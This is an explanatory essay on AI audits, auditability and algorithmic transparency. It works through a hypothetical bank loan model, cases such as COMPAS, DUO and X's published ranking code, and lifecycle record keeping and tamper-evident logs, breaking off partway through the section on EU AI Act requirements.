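# Auditability and Algorithmic Transparency as Requirements for Responsible AI

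## What an AI audit is and what makes a system auditable

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation that makes or uses it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. A system is auditable if its properties, and those of the organisation around it, allow someone to make this assessment independently and reliably.

The ideas of an audit and of auditability both come from older fields. The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and modern auditing began in Britain with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety audits of workplaces, food and aircraft developed separately. Social scientists also use "audit" for a field experiment in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's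 name, and count the replies.

AI auditing borrows from all of these, which is one reason people use the term loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 works on audits of AI systems with several interacting parts. Nearly two-thirds propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. The review also notes that practices labelled "AI audit" often lack independent oversight, which auditors in other industries treat as basic.

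### The parts of an audit

Suppose a bank buys a model from a software vendor to screen applicants for personal loans. The model uses each applicant's form and credit history to produce a score that estimates how likely they are to repay. The bank chooses a cut-off, approves applicants who score above it and refuses the rest, though a loan officer can overrule the result. The vendor says the model is accurate and treats men and women alike, and the bank repeats this to its customers and regulator.

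An auditor of this arrangement must first decide whether to examine the model alone or the whole process of deciding on loans, because the choice affects what the audit can find. A model that did well in the vendor's tests can still go wrong at the bank, for instance because the bank's form asks for monthly income and the model takes a yearly figure. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI covered the model and only 3% covered the full system.

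A general standard already covers the other parts. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which auditors gather objective evidence and use it to determine how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements, which in the loan case might be the law against discrimination, the bank's lending policy and the vendor's own promises. Objective evidence is "data supporting the existence or verity of something", and auditors can get it by observing, measuring or testing. They compare the evidence with each criterion to reach a finding, then weigh all the findings together to reach a conclusion.

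The judgement has to be independent. At a minimum, this means that the people who carry out an audit are not responsible for the thing they audit, a condition set out in an ISO note that the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces. The audit ends with a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It calls for the report to give the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the level of confidence, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and recommendations for fixing problems.

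Tests, evaluations, verifications and assessments can all contribute to an audit, but none is an audit on its own. If the vendor runs ten thousand old applications through the model and counts the mistakes, it has tested the model, but nobody has yet decided how many mistakes are too many. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as that the vendor trained the model on loans from certain years. They use "assessment" to cover both. An auditor may do all of these things, but has to do them systematically, against criteria, and then report a conclusion.

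An impact assessment differs from an audit mainly in timing. The bank would write one before buying the model, setting out whom the system might harm and what the bank would do about it. *Making Audits Meaningful* (2020), a policy paper from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), states that impact assessments usually precede adoption, while audits can happen at any time and more than once. The paper also distinguishes audits from occasional inspections because a formal procedure with known rules gives an audit its credibility. An auditor can later use the impact assessment as evidence, comparing what the bank expected with what happened.

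### The lifecycle and the people in it

An auditor may need to examine any stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to its shutdown. In the loan case, different organisations do the work at different stages.

| Stage | What happens in the loan case | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | The bank decides to automate screening; the vendor decides what the score should predict | Bank and vendor |
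| Data | The vendor collects past loans and marks which ones borrowers repaid | Vendor |
| Training | The vendor fits the model to those loans | Vendor |
| Testing | The vendor measures errors; the bank tries the model on its own past applicants | Vendor and bank |
| Deployment | The bank connects the model to its application form and sets the cut-off | Bank |
| Monitoring | The bank follows approvals, defaults and complaints; the vendor issues updates | Bank and vendor |
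| Retirement | The bank switches the model off and decides which records to keep | Bank |

The vendor is the developer, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The other parties are the auditor, the regulator that supervises the bank, and the applicants. The applicants are the affected people, including those who never learn that a model scored them.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that descriptions of machine learning tend to miss the stages before data collection and after deployment. Their own list of stages starts with commissioning, which includes procurement, and ends with investigation. Procurement matters because if a bank signs a contract that gives it no right to inspect the vendor, an auditor it hires later will probably have no such right either. Cobbe, Lee and Singh cite an Australian applicant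 who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and got no answer, because the system came from a third party and was protected by intellectual property law.

The parties also determine the type of audit. In an internal audit, which ISO calls a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself or has others do so on its behalf. ISO divides external audits into two types. The bank's audit of its vendor is a second-party audit, because the bank is a customer with an interest in the result. A third-party audit is one by an independent auditing organisation or a public authority. Internal auditors can catch faults before release, but the public and other outsiders tend not to find them credible, and their results are seldom shared outside the organisation. An external auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

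### What makes a system auditable

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of a system, together with the processes for developing, testing, deploying and maintaining it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. They add that this holds "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". The words they set apart are easy to run together:

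- Algorithmic transparency is the availability of information about how a system works, what its makers built it from and how people use it.
- Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why the system produced a given output.
- Accountability is a relationship. In the model that Cobbe and colleagues take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, an actor owes an account to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public, and consequences can follow from the account.

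Verma and colleagues claim that auditability does not depend on the other properties, but they also write that transparency and explainability contribute critically to effective audits, and that the opacity of complex models is a serious barrier to auditors. These statements are compatible because the same system can be auditable for some claims and not for others. To find out whether the bank approves men and women at the same rate, an auditor needs only the decisions and the applicants' sex. But to find out whether the model uses home address as a stand-in for ethnicity, the auditor will want to experiment with the model or look inside it.

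American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, and Verma and colleagues describe the case as "auditability gone wrong". Journalists at ProPublica were still able to audit the tool in 2016 by examining its outcomes. They found that among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe disputed that this amounted to bias. Outsiders could measure the tool's error rates without being able to see how it arrived at a score.

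Some definitions are stricter. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in schools and universities, counts a system as auditable only if institutions can inspect its knowledge and reasoning through independent third parties, not only through the vendor's own interface. The worry behind this is reasonable, since a school that cannot inspect a product cannot verify the vendor's claims about accuracy or bias. But requiring explainability would make the loan model unauditable even for questions that a table of decisions could settle, so the looser definition is more useful.

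Cobbe and colleagues prefer the term "reviewability", which focuses on records. They take it from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges examine whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on correct facts and avoided even the appearance of bias. They mostly do not ask whether the decision itself was right, and the law imposes no general duty to give reasons. A reviewer can ask similar questions about an automated process, without understanding the model's internals, by looking at which factors the designers chose, which data they trained on, what went into the model for a particular decision and how staff used the result.

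A reviewable process is one whose managers, developers and users systematically keep records and logs at every stage. These records must be selective, because a mass of badly chosen information can hide as much as secrecy does. Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people owed an account. They also identify "unwitting opacity", which arises when staff do not think to record who decided what, rather than from secrecy or mathematics. Verma and colleagues include reviewability in their concept of auditability. The two still differ in emphasis, since reviewability centres on records while auditability also includes an auditor's ability to test the system directly.

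### Two hard cases

Suppose the vendor publishes nothing about the loan model. Applicants do not know which factors count, and the bank's loan officers see only a score. But the financial regulator can arrive without notice, read the code and training records, run the model on any applications it chooses, and question the engineers.

This system is auditable because the regulator can check almost any claim about it. Brundage and colleagues would not call it transparent, because they reserve that word for full public disclosure, though others also use it when a company informs only a regulator. The system may or may not be explainable. The bank is accountable to the regulator if the regulator can order changes or impose penalties, but an applicant learns only what the regulator chooses to report. Brundage and colleagues defend such arrangements because many details are legitimately confidential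 and take an expert to interpret. There is also a precedent in financial auditors, who have long examined private books and published conclusions that investors rely on. The applicant still has to trust the regulator instead of the bank.

In the reverse case, the bank sends every refused applicant a clear letter saying that their debts are too high for their income. It stores nothing else, so it has no record of the model's input data, the version that ran, the score or the name of the officer who let the refusal stand.

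According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), an explanation must give people enough information to verify it and to object, not just sound plausible. Suppose that last March a bank used a vendor's model to assess loan applications and told each rejected applicant that their debts were too high. An applicant with low debts could protest, but could not learn whether the bank had given the model a wrong figure or whether people with the same debts got loans. An auditor could test the current model with invented applications, but this would reveal little about the March decisions if the vendor has updated the model since.

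In 2019, Buenos Aires began using a system that matched passers-by on street cameras against a database of fugitives. According to Verma and colleagues, the system lacked logging and accuracy records. It took litigation to reveal that police had improperly run searches on nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives, and that at least 140 wrongful stops or arrests had followed. A court ruled the system unconstitutional in 2022.

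A true and simple explanation of how a system works can still leave out important facts about its effects. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a short set of rules between 2012 and 2023 to help decide whose grant to check. The rules were based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, and anyone could have followed them. They indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background, but this emerged only when DUO gave outside auditors its data and documents.

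### Why responsible AI would require auditability

Being responsible for an AI system means, at least in part, answering for claims about it. Those answers count for little unless other people can check them, and checking requires evidence and access. Anyone who wants to build or use AI responsibly therefore has to keep it auditable.

The argument needs the words "in part" because one can object that responsibility is about doing no harm, and that a bank with a fair model and no paperwork has wronged nobody. A harder objection is that a company that claims nothing has nothing to answer for. Brundage and colleagues see this danger, since if a company says only that it thought about safety before release, confirming the statement is of little use. They therefore want auditors to apply laws and industry standards as well as the company's own claims. The argument is stronger with the same change,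 which makes the bank accountable for its conduct as well as its promises.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* describes responsibility for AI as spread across developers, data providers, deployers, users and regulators, with gaps between them. The bank, for example, can blame the model while the vendor blames the cut-off. Auditability helps because an auditor with good records can trace which party made the decision that went wrong.

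People outside a company should be able to check its AI systems. Without outside scrutiny, a company that checks itself has a conflict of interest, because the people who judge whether a product is ready work under pressure to release it. In-house teams do sometimes find their own employer's faults. Twitter's team confirmed that the software cropping its picture previews favoured white faces, and the company stopped using it for most images. But users had already shown the problem in public experiments, and Twitter had opened the code to outsiders. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that the public should have to evaluate the models that make decisions about them, and a regulator or a court can do the checking on their behalf. The effort required also depends on the system, and a spelling checker needs far less checking than a loan model.

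The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Outsiders can test claims about a system's outputs without internal access. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial face-analysis services this way on a diverse set of faces. It found that IBM's product got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 1% for lighter-skinned men, and IBM later improved its system. But an outsider could not have determined how IBM chose its training data or what its staff knew before release.

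The argument establishes only that auditability is necessary for responsible AI. An auditable system can still be unfair, and it can go years without an audit. DUO used its rules for about eleven years. The ministerial apology and the €61 million compensation plan for more than 10,000 students came only after outsiders had examined those rules.

European policy gives auditability a similar supporting role. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set out seven requirements for AI systems. Auditability is part of the accountability requirement, along with redress for people whom a system harms, and the group considered it most important "in critical applications". Transparency is a separate requirement that covers explanations and traceability, the ability to follow a decision back to the data, model version and people behind it.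 In 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. A bank that completes it may produce useful evidence for an auditor, but the checklist is not an independent audit.

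## What transparent algorithms reveal and what they leave hidden

People call an algorithm transparent in two senses. Sometimes they mean that the model is simple enough for a person to read and work through by hand, and sometimes that its maker or user has published information about it, even if nobody could follow the model itself. An algorithm can be transparent in only one of these senses. For example, a bank could keep a one-page loan score secret, or a company could publish every number inside a neural network that readers still wouldn't understand.

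### Models that a person can read

Suppose the vendor replaced its loan model with the table below, and the bank approved anyone who scored at least 4 points.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payments in the past two years | +2 |
| Debt repayments take less than 35% of income | +2 |
| At least two years in the current job | +1 |
| At least five years of credit history | +1 |
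| Three or more other loan applications in the past six months | −1 |

One applicant has missed no payments, has spent three years in her job and has eight years of credit history. Her repayments take 40% of her income, and the bank's file shows four other recent applications. She scores 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the bank refuses her. From the table, she can see that cutting her repayments below 35% of her income would raise her score to 5. If she made only two other applications, she can also see that the bank made a mistake, because she should have scored 4 and got the loan.

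An auditor can see at once from the table that the score does not use home address, but needs data on past applicants to learn whether the points predict repayment, or whether the rule about time in a job excludes more women than men. It also took data to expose the simple rules that DUO used to choose students for checks.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces points scores to a parole model of 1928, which gave offenders points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Software can now use data to choose which facts to score and how many points each gets. One of Rudin's examples uses age and earlier arrests to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release. A score of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

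Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rest on models like these. The common alternative is to keep a complicated model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. If the second model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people cannot tell whether the explanation they received is one of them. The second model can also match the original's predictions while relying on different factors. For example, a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record will produce results that correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could match its predictions well even though the model does not use race.

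Complicated models also give staff more chances to make data-entry mistakes. COMPAS, the American reoffending tool, uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a defendant's form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. For the five-line loan score, it would be about 5%. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and that many judges may not know this.

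Rudin rejects the common assumption among researchers that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data that comes in meaningful columns, such as a loan form. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1% in performance. The team benefited more from being able to read the results, which exposed errors in the data.

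Rudin describes a model with three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The software that found these rules minimises the share of cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

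This is good evidence against assuming that a black box is necessary, but it does not show that a readable model will always match one. One percentage point may also matter to a bank, since it amounts to 1,000 decisions among 100,000 applicants. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build. One of Rudin's policy proposals handles the uncertainty well by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The bank could then see how much accuracy it would gain by giving up a model it can read. Rudin also suggests a stronger rule that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well.

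For other tasks, such as transcribing speech or answering a question in English, no simple model like a table of points will work. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where a readable model is harder to define but may still be possible in some form. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what companies publish to understand the large models behind chatbots. They can depend on it for simple models too. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if its maker did not treat it as a trade secret.

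### Kinds of published information

Publishing information about the loan model could mean any of several things, and each would help a different reader.

| What the bank or vendor publishes | Question it helps answer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's existence and purpose | Does a model score applicants, and who runs it? | Applicants, journalists, regulators |
| Source code | What steps does the program follow? | Programmers |
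| Model weights, the numbers set by training | What score would an invented applicant get? | Researchers who can run the model |
| A summary of the training data | Whose loans did the model learn from? | Researchers and the bank |
| Documentation | What is the model for, and how did it do in tests? | The bank, auditors, regulators |
| Reasons for one decision | Why did the bank refuse me? | The refused applicant |

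Code often explains the least about why a model behaves as it does, although it gets the most attention. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Someone who wants to know why the loan model refuses young applicants would therefore learn more from the past loans than from the program that processed them.

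The best-known form of documentation is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card is a short document that lists a model's intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, and its test results for different groups of people. A card for the loan model might give separate error rates for men and women and list mortgages as a use to avoid. Because the vendor would write the card, an auditor should check its claims.

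The reason given for a single decision is often a small change that would have reversed it, such as having $1,000 less debt. An applicant can act on that without understanding the model. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from one person to another, and that it leaves out circumstances missing from the model's data. In the points example, the refused woman had two ways to reach 4 points, and a letter that mentioned only her debts would have hidden the possible error in her file.

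Transparency about how a system works does not help people who do not know that the system exists. Public registers address that problem. In December 2022 the Netherlands opened a register in which ministries, agencies and municipalities describe the algorithms they use. Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made a requirement for central departments in 2024. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by that January. Readers cannot tell from a short register alone whether the state uses few algorithms or officials have not listed them.

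### How much AI companies disclose

Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, differ widely in what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on a 100-point scale. Each point corresponds to an indicator, a specific piece of information that a company should disclose about the resources used to build its main model, the model itself or its use after release. Companies earn some of the points, for example, by disclosing the top five sources of each type of training data. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers used AI agents to search for information on the other six and checked the results by hand.

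The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. They published plenty of test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much of a good result is due to the test questions having been in the training data.

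The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. These swings are partly due to changes in the method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, in which companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added companies, including Chinese ones. Still, some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

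The index also shows how little people can learn from a model's weights about where the model came from. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let outsiders download the weights of their main models, yet they averaged only 30 points. IBM and AI21 Labs do the same and averaged 81. A researcher can use the weights to run a model and experiment on it, but they do not contain a list of its data sources. The index measures what companies disclose, so an auditor would still have to check whether a high-scoring company's disclosures are true.

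### X's ranking code

X, formerly Twitter, has gone further than other large social networks in publishing the code that chooses posts for its users, so its releases are a good test of what published code can reveal. The code runs "For You", the app's default feed.

For each post that might appear, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a ranking weight and adds up the results:

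Score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocking and reporting have negative weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A more provocative post, with a 5% chance of each, scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 and ranks higher in the feed. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a large influence on what people see.

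When Twitter first published its code in March 2023, these weights were not in it. The company changed them often and stored them elsewhere, so it had to publish them separately, and Narayanan considered them the most important part of the release. The code did show that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. But outsiders could not calculate how many extra readers this brought, because a post's reach also depends on how people react to it. Twitter withheld the trained models and its users' data, which would have exposed private information. It also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, to stop people from gaming them. Outsiders could not use the published material to find out why a particular person had seen a particular post.

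The new version of the code that X published in January 2026 was in some ways less informative. X had replaced much of the old system with a model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's xAI. The media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that any political bias would now be in the trained model, where readers of the code cannot see it. X published neither that model nor its training data, and it withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". The computer scientist John Thickstun said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the release gave a pretence of transparency and that nobody could really use it for an audit.

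X then released more in May, and its release notes (X, 2026) describe a small trained model that outsiders could run, along with code for placing advertisements. But the developer Björn Roberg (2026) examined the release in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* and found that files defining more than sixty settings, including the ranking weights, were missing.

In August, X published the weights and the code for its content filters. This made the published material 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders could now see how much a predicted reply counts relative to a predicted like and the order in which the filters run, and they could search the published rules for any that favoured a particular account. They still could not reproduce a real user's feed, because X withheld the trained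 model used on its live service, some of the rule files and the auction that selects advertisements.

Someone reading the code also cannot confirm that X runs it. Several Slashdot readers raised this problem, and Musk had in effect conceded it a month earlier. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), he promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched it. That check would require access to X's own systems, which publishing the code does not provide.

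For most users, a tool that X released alongside the August code is probably more useful than the code itself. People who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a file showing any labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach. Washenko (2026) reported in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that X added notices in September about posts it had made less visible because of local laws. Users do ask whether X has limited their reach, and they can now check, although they have to trust that X lists every label.

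Researchers have also studied the feed without relying on the code. In an experiment that Nature Asia (2026) summarises, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned some users to the algorithmic feed and others to a chronological one. Those on the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. According to 404 Media, another team compared users' stated values with the posts they saw and found that the algorithm tended to amplify posts at odds with those values, partly because X counts an angry reply as engagement.

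Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that this was out of date. He said that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, and that this had greatly reduced the amount of ragebait. Outsiders can use published weights to help check whether X made such a change, but they would have to observe people's feeds again to find out whether it reduced ragebait.

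### Whether accountability needs the code

X's releases fit an argument in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. The paper gives the example of a visa lottery. The code might correctly pick winners at random, but someone reading it could not tell whether officials ran it once or kept running it until a friend's name came up. Publishing the code is often unnecessary because there are other ways to check a decision, including cryptographic proofs that the operator followed a fixed rule.

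Whether code is worth publishing depends on what people want to find out. Reading Twitter's code, for example, was enough to establish that the company had programmed in a boost for subscribers, which an experiment on users might never have isolated.

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency, several of which concern power. People may learn how a system works and still be unable to change it, and disclosure can leave individuals to find, read and act on the information themselves. Disclosure can also do harm, for example by exposing private data, and an organisation can hide important facts among many trivial ones. Ananny and Crawford warn against treating secrecy and complete openness as the only options. They doubt that openness necessarily creates trust, and they note that professionals can guard their expertise by controlling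 what others see. The remaining limits are closer to the problems with X's code. Seeing a system is different from understanding it, even its engineers may be unable to explain it, and it may change after publication.

These are reasons to expect less from transparency, but they do not amount to a case for secrecy. Publication has an advantage that an appointed auditor cannot offer, which is that people nobody chose can look for faults nobody asked about. ProPublica's study of COMPAS is the best-known example. In 2016 its journalists used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with court records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. Their counts for Black and white defendants were:

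| Outcome and COMPAS label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

The first two rows show the twofold gap in mistaken higher-risk labels, which were given to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not (23%). Northpointe replied that a label meant much the same for either group. The table supports that too, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labelled higher risk went on to reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that a conflict like this is unavoidable when recorded reoffending differs between groups and the predictions are imperfect. A readable model would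 not remove the conflict. Rudin's three rules use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data.

The journalists found something important without an official appointment, and their finding started a debate about which kind of fairness courts should want. They needed only a record of scores and outcomes, which they got through Florida's public records law. Applicants to a private bank would have no such right to see each other's scores.

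ProPublica's journalists did not have the COMPAS formula, but they also fitted a statistical model to the scores and concluded that race was linked to higher ones even after they accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that this does not show that COMPAS uses race, because the tool may handle age in a way that ProPublica's simpler model could not capture. ProPublica had published its data and analysis, so other researchers could test its conclusions as well as Northpointe's.

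## Records kept from design to retirement

ProPublica's audit of COMPAS relied on records that public bodies already kept. An auditor of the loan model also depends on records, but the bank and its vendor decide which ones to keep. If they keep the right ones, the auditor can trace every refusal.

Each stage of the lifecycle needs its own record, because people at later stages usually cannot reconstruct what happened earlier.

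| Stage | Record to keep | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | What the score should predict, why, and which alternatives the designers rejected | Whether they considered a simpler or fairer option |
| Data | Where the past loans came from and every later change to them | Whose loans are missing or wrongly labelled |
| Training | Code version, dataset version and settings | How the vendor produced this model |
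| Testing | Every result, including failures | Whether anyone knew of a fault before release |
| Deployment | Who approved the release, the cut-off and the connection to the bank's form | Who made a faulty choice at the bank |
| Monitoring | A log of each decision, plus updates, complaints and incidents | What happened to a particular applicant |
| Retirement | When and why the bank switched the model off, and where the old versions and records are | Whether anyone can still check old decisions |

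Data lineage is the history of where data came from and what people did to it afterwards. Suppose the vendor bought records of 200,000 past loans and deleted the 15,000 that gave no employer's name. That would remove many self-employed borrowers, and the model would learn little about them. The final dataset would not show the deletion, so an auditor would need a note of it.

Versioning means giving a permanent label to each state of the code, data and model. *Record keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, links the EU's logging rules to this practice. It suggests a unique identifier for each dataset and a number for each training run, so that someone can later reconstruct how a company made its model.

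Records of rejected designs and failed tests matter when an auditor judges the vendor's conduct, but they are easy to leave out because nobody needs them to run the model. If a vendor saw in testing that its model wrongly refused more women than men and released it anyway, the auditor should judge it differently from a vendor that discovered the problem after release.

### Tracing one refused loan

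Suppose the bank refuses an applicant in March because her debts are too high for her income. She earns €3,000 a month and repays €600, which is only 20%, so she complains. The auditor looks up her application in the bank's log. Version 4.2 of the model gave her a score of 570, below the bank's cut-off of 600, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal. The log also contains the figures the model received, including an income of 3,000.

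According to the vendor's documentation, the model is designed to take yearly income as input. It therefore treated €3,000 as her yearly income and calculated her yearly repayments of €7,200 as 240% of it. The bank's deployment records list the team that connected the application form to the model in January and the manager who approved the work. The team had tested the model on past applicants, but the bank's old database stored yearly incomes, so the tests did not reveal the error. The auditor traces version 4.2 to its training run and dataset and confirms that the vendor also used yearly incomes. The fault is in the bank's connection, and everyone who has applied through the form since January may need a new decision.

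If the bank had not logged what the model received, the auditor could not have told a faulty connection from a bad model. Without the version number, the auditor might have tested the wrong model. Without the deployment records, the auditor could have found the error but not identified who approved it. And if the vendor had kept no training records, the bank could have blamed the vendor's data, and neither company could have proved its case.

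### Rerunning the decision

The auditor can confirm the error by running the application again, once with an income of 3,000 and once with 36,000. If the first run gives 570 again, the auditor has reproduced the original score, and the second run will give the score the applicant should have received.

This works only if everything that affected the score is the same as it was in March. The auditor needs the trained model, the data as the model received them, the code that prepared those data, the same versions of the supporting software and any settings that controlled randomness. To trace how the score led to the refusal, the auditor also needs the March cut-off and the officer's decision.

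Training a new model on the same data is not a good substitute for keeping the old one. *Statement 4*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, describes reproducibility in development as "achieving similar model performance with the same dataset". That is a sensible test of a training method, but two models with similar performance can treat the same person differently. If each model judges 90% of applicants correctly, the two could disagree on up to 20% of applicants, because they may make their mistakes on different people.

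Components from other companies make reruns harder. A credit agency may have updated the applicant's file since March, so the bank has to store the answer it received at the time. If a vendor runs the model on its own computers, the bank has no copy of the model. The vendor could replace the model but keep its name, and a rerun in June would then test a different model without the bank knowing.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which presents a framework for auditing AI agents, records both the model name a researcher requests and the name the provider reports back. These records reveal a change of model only if the provider reports a new name.

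The bank can also use its contract to require the vendor to number every version, announce updates and keep old versions available. It can send the model the same hundred invented applications every morning and check whether the scores change. A chatbot would need a more careful comparison, because its answers can vary even when nobody has updated it. If a rerun is impossible, the auditor can still use a good log to trace the March decision, but cannot find out what the model would have done with the correct income.

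### Logs that reveal tampering

An ordinary log is a file that someone with the right password can edit after a complaint. A tamper-evident log does not prevent this, but it lets other people detect it. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any record into a short value called a hash. The hash of each entry depends on the record and on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

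Here record_i is the entry at position i, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes a record, its hash and every hash after it should change.

Suppose a log contains only three applicants' scores. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the score, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from h_0 = 0.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Hash |
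|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | Remainder of (31 × 0 + 640) ÷ 97 | 58 |
| 2 | 540 | Remainder of (31 × 58 + 540) ÷ 97 | 10 |
| 3 | 710 | Remainder of (31 × 10 + 710) ÷ 97 | 50 |

A loan officer approves a loan for the second applicant, a friend, although the score is below 600. To hide this, the officer later changes the recorded score from 540 to 620. Anyone who recalculates the hashes now gets 90 for the second and 8 for the third, which do not match the log. Deleting the entry would not hide the approval either, because the last hash would become 83.

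The officer could also replace the old hashes with 90 and 8, and the log would be consistent again. To detect this, the bank can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the regulator. Engineers call this anchoring. If the regulator has 50 and the log now ends in 8, someone has changed it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the logs of AI agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Someone could still rewrite entries made since the last anchoring, which could be up to a day's worth if the bank sends its hash each midnight.

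The toy function is far too weak for real use, because the officer could have changed 540 to 637, which is above the cut-off and also gives a hash of 10. Engineers instead use functions such as SHA-256, which should make such a substitute infeasible to find.

Even a perfect chain protects only the entries people record. If the officer turns someone away by phone and records nothing, there is no entry to check. An auditor may find such gaps by comparing the log with another source. For example, the bank's website might have received 1,000 applications in a week when the log contains only 992. Entries can also be false from the start. In the March case, the chain would prove only that nobody had altered the wrong income since the bank logged it.

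### What EU law requires and when

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires many of these records for systems it classifies as high-risk. The loan model is one of these systems because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the vendor the "provider".

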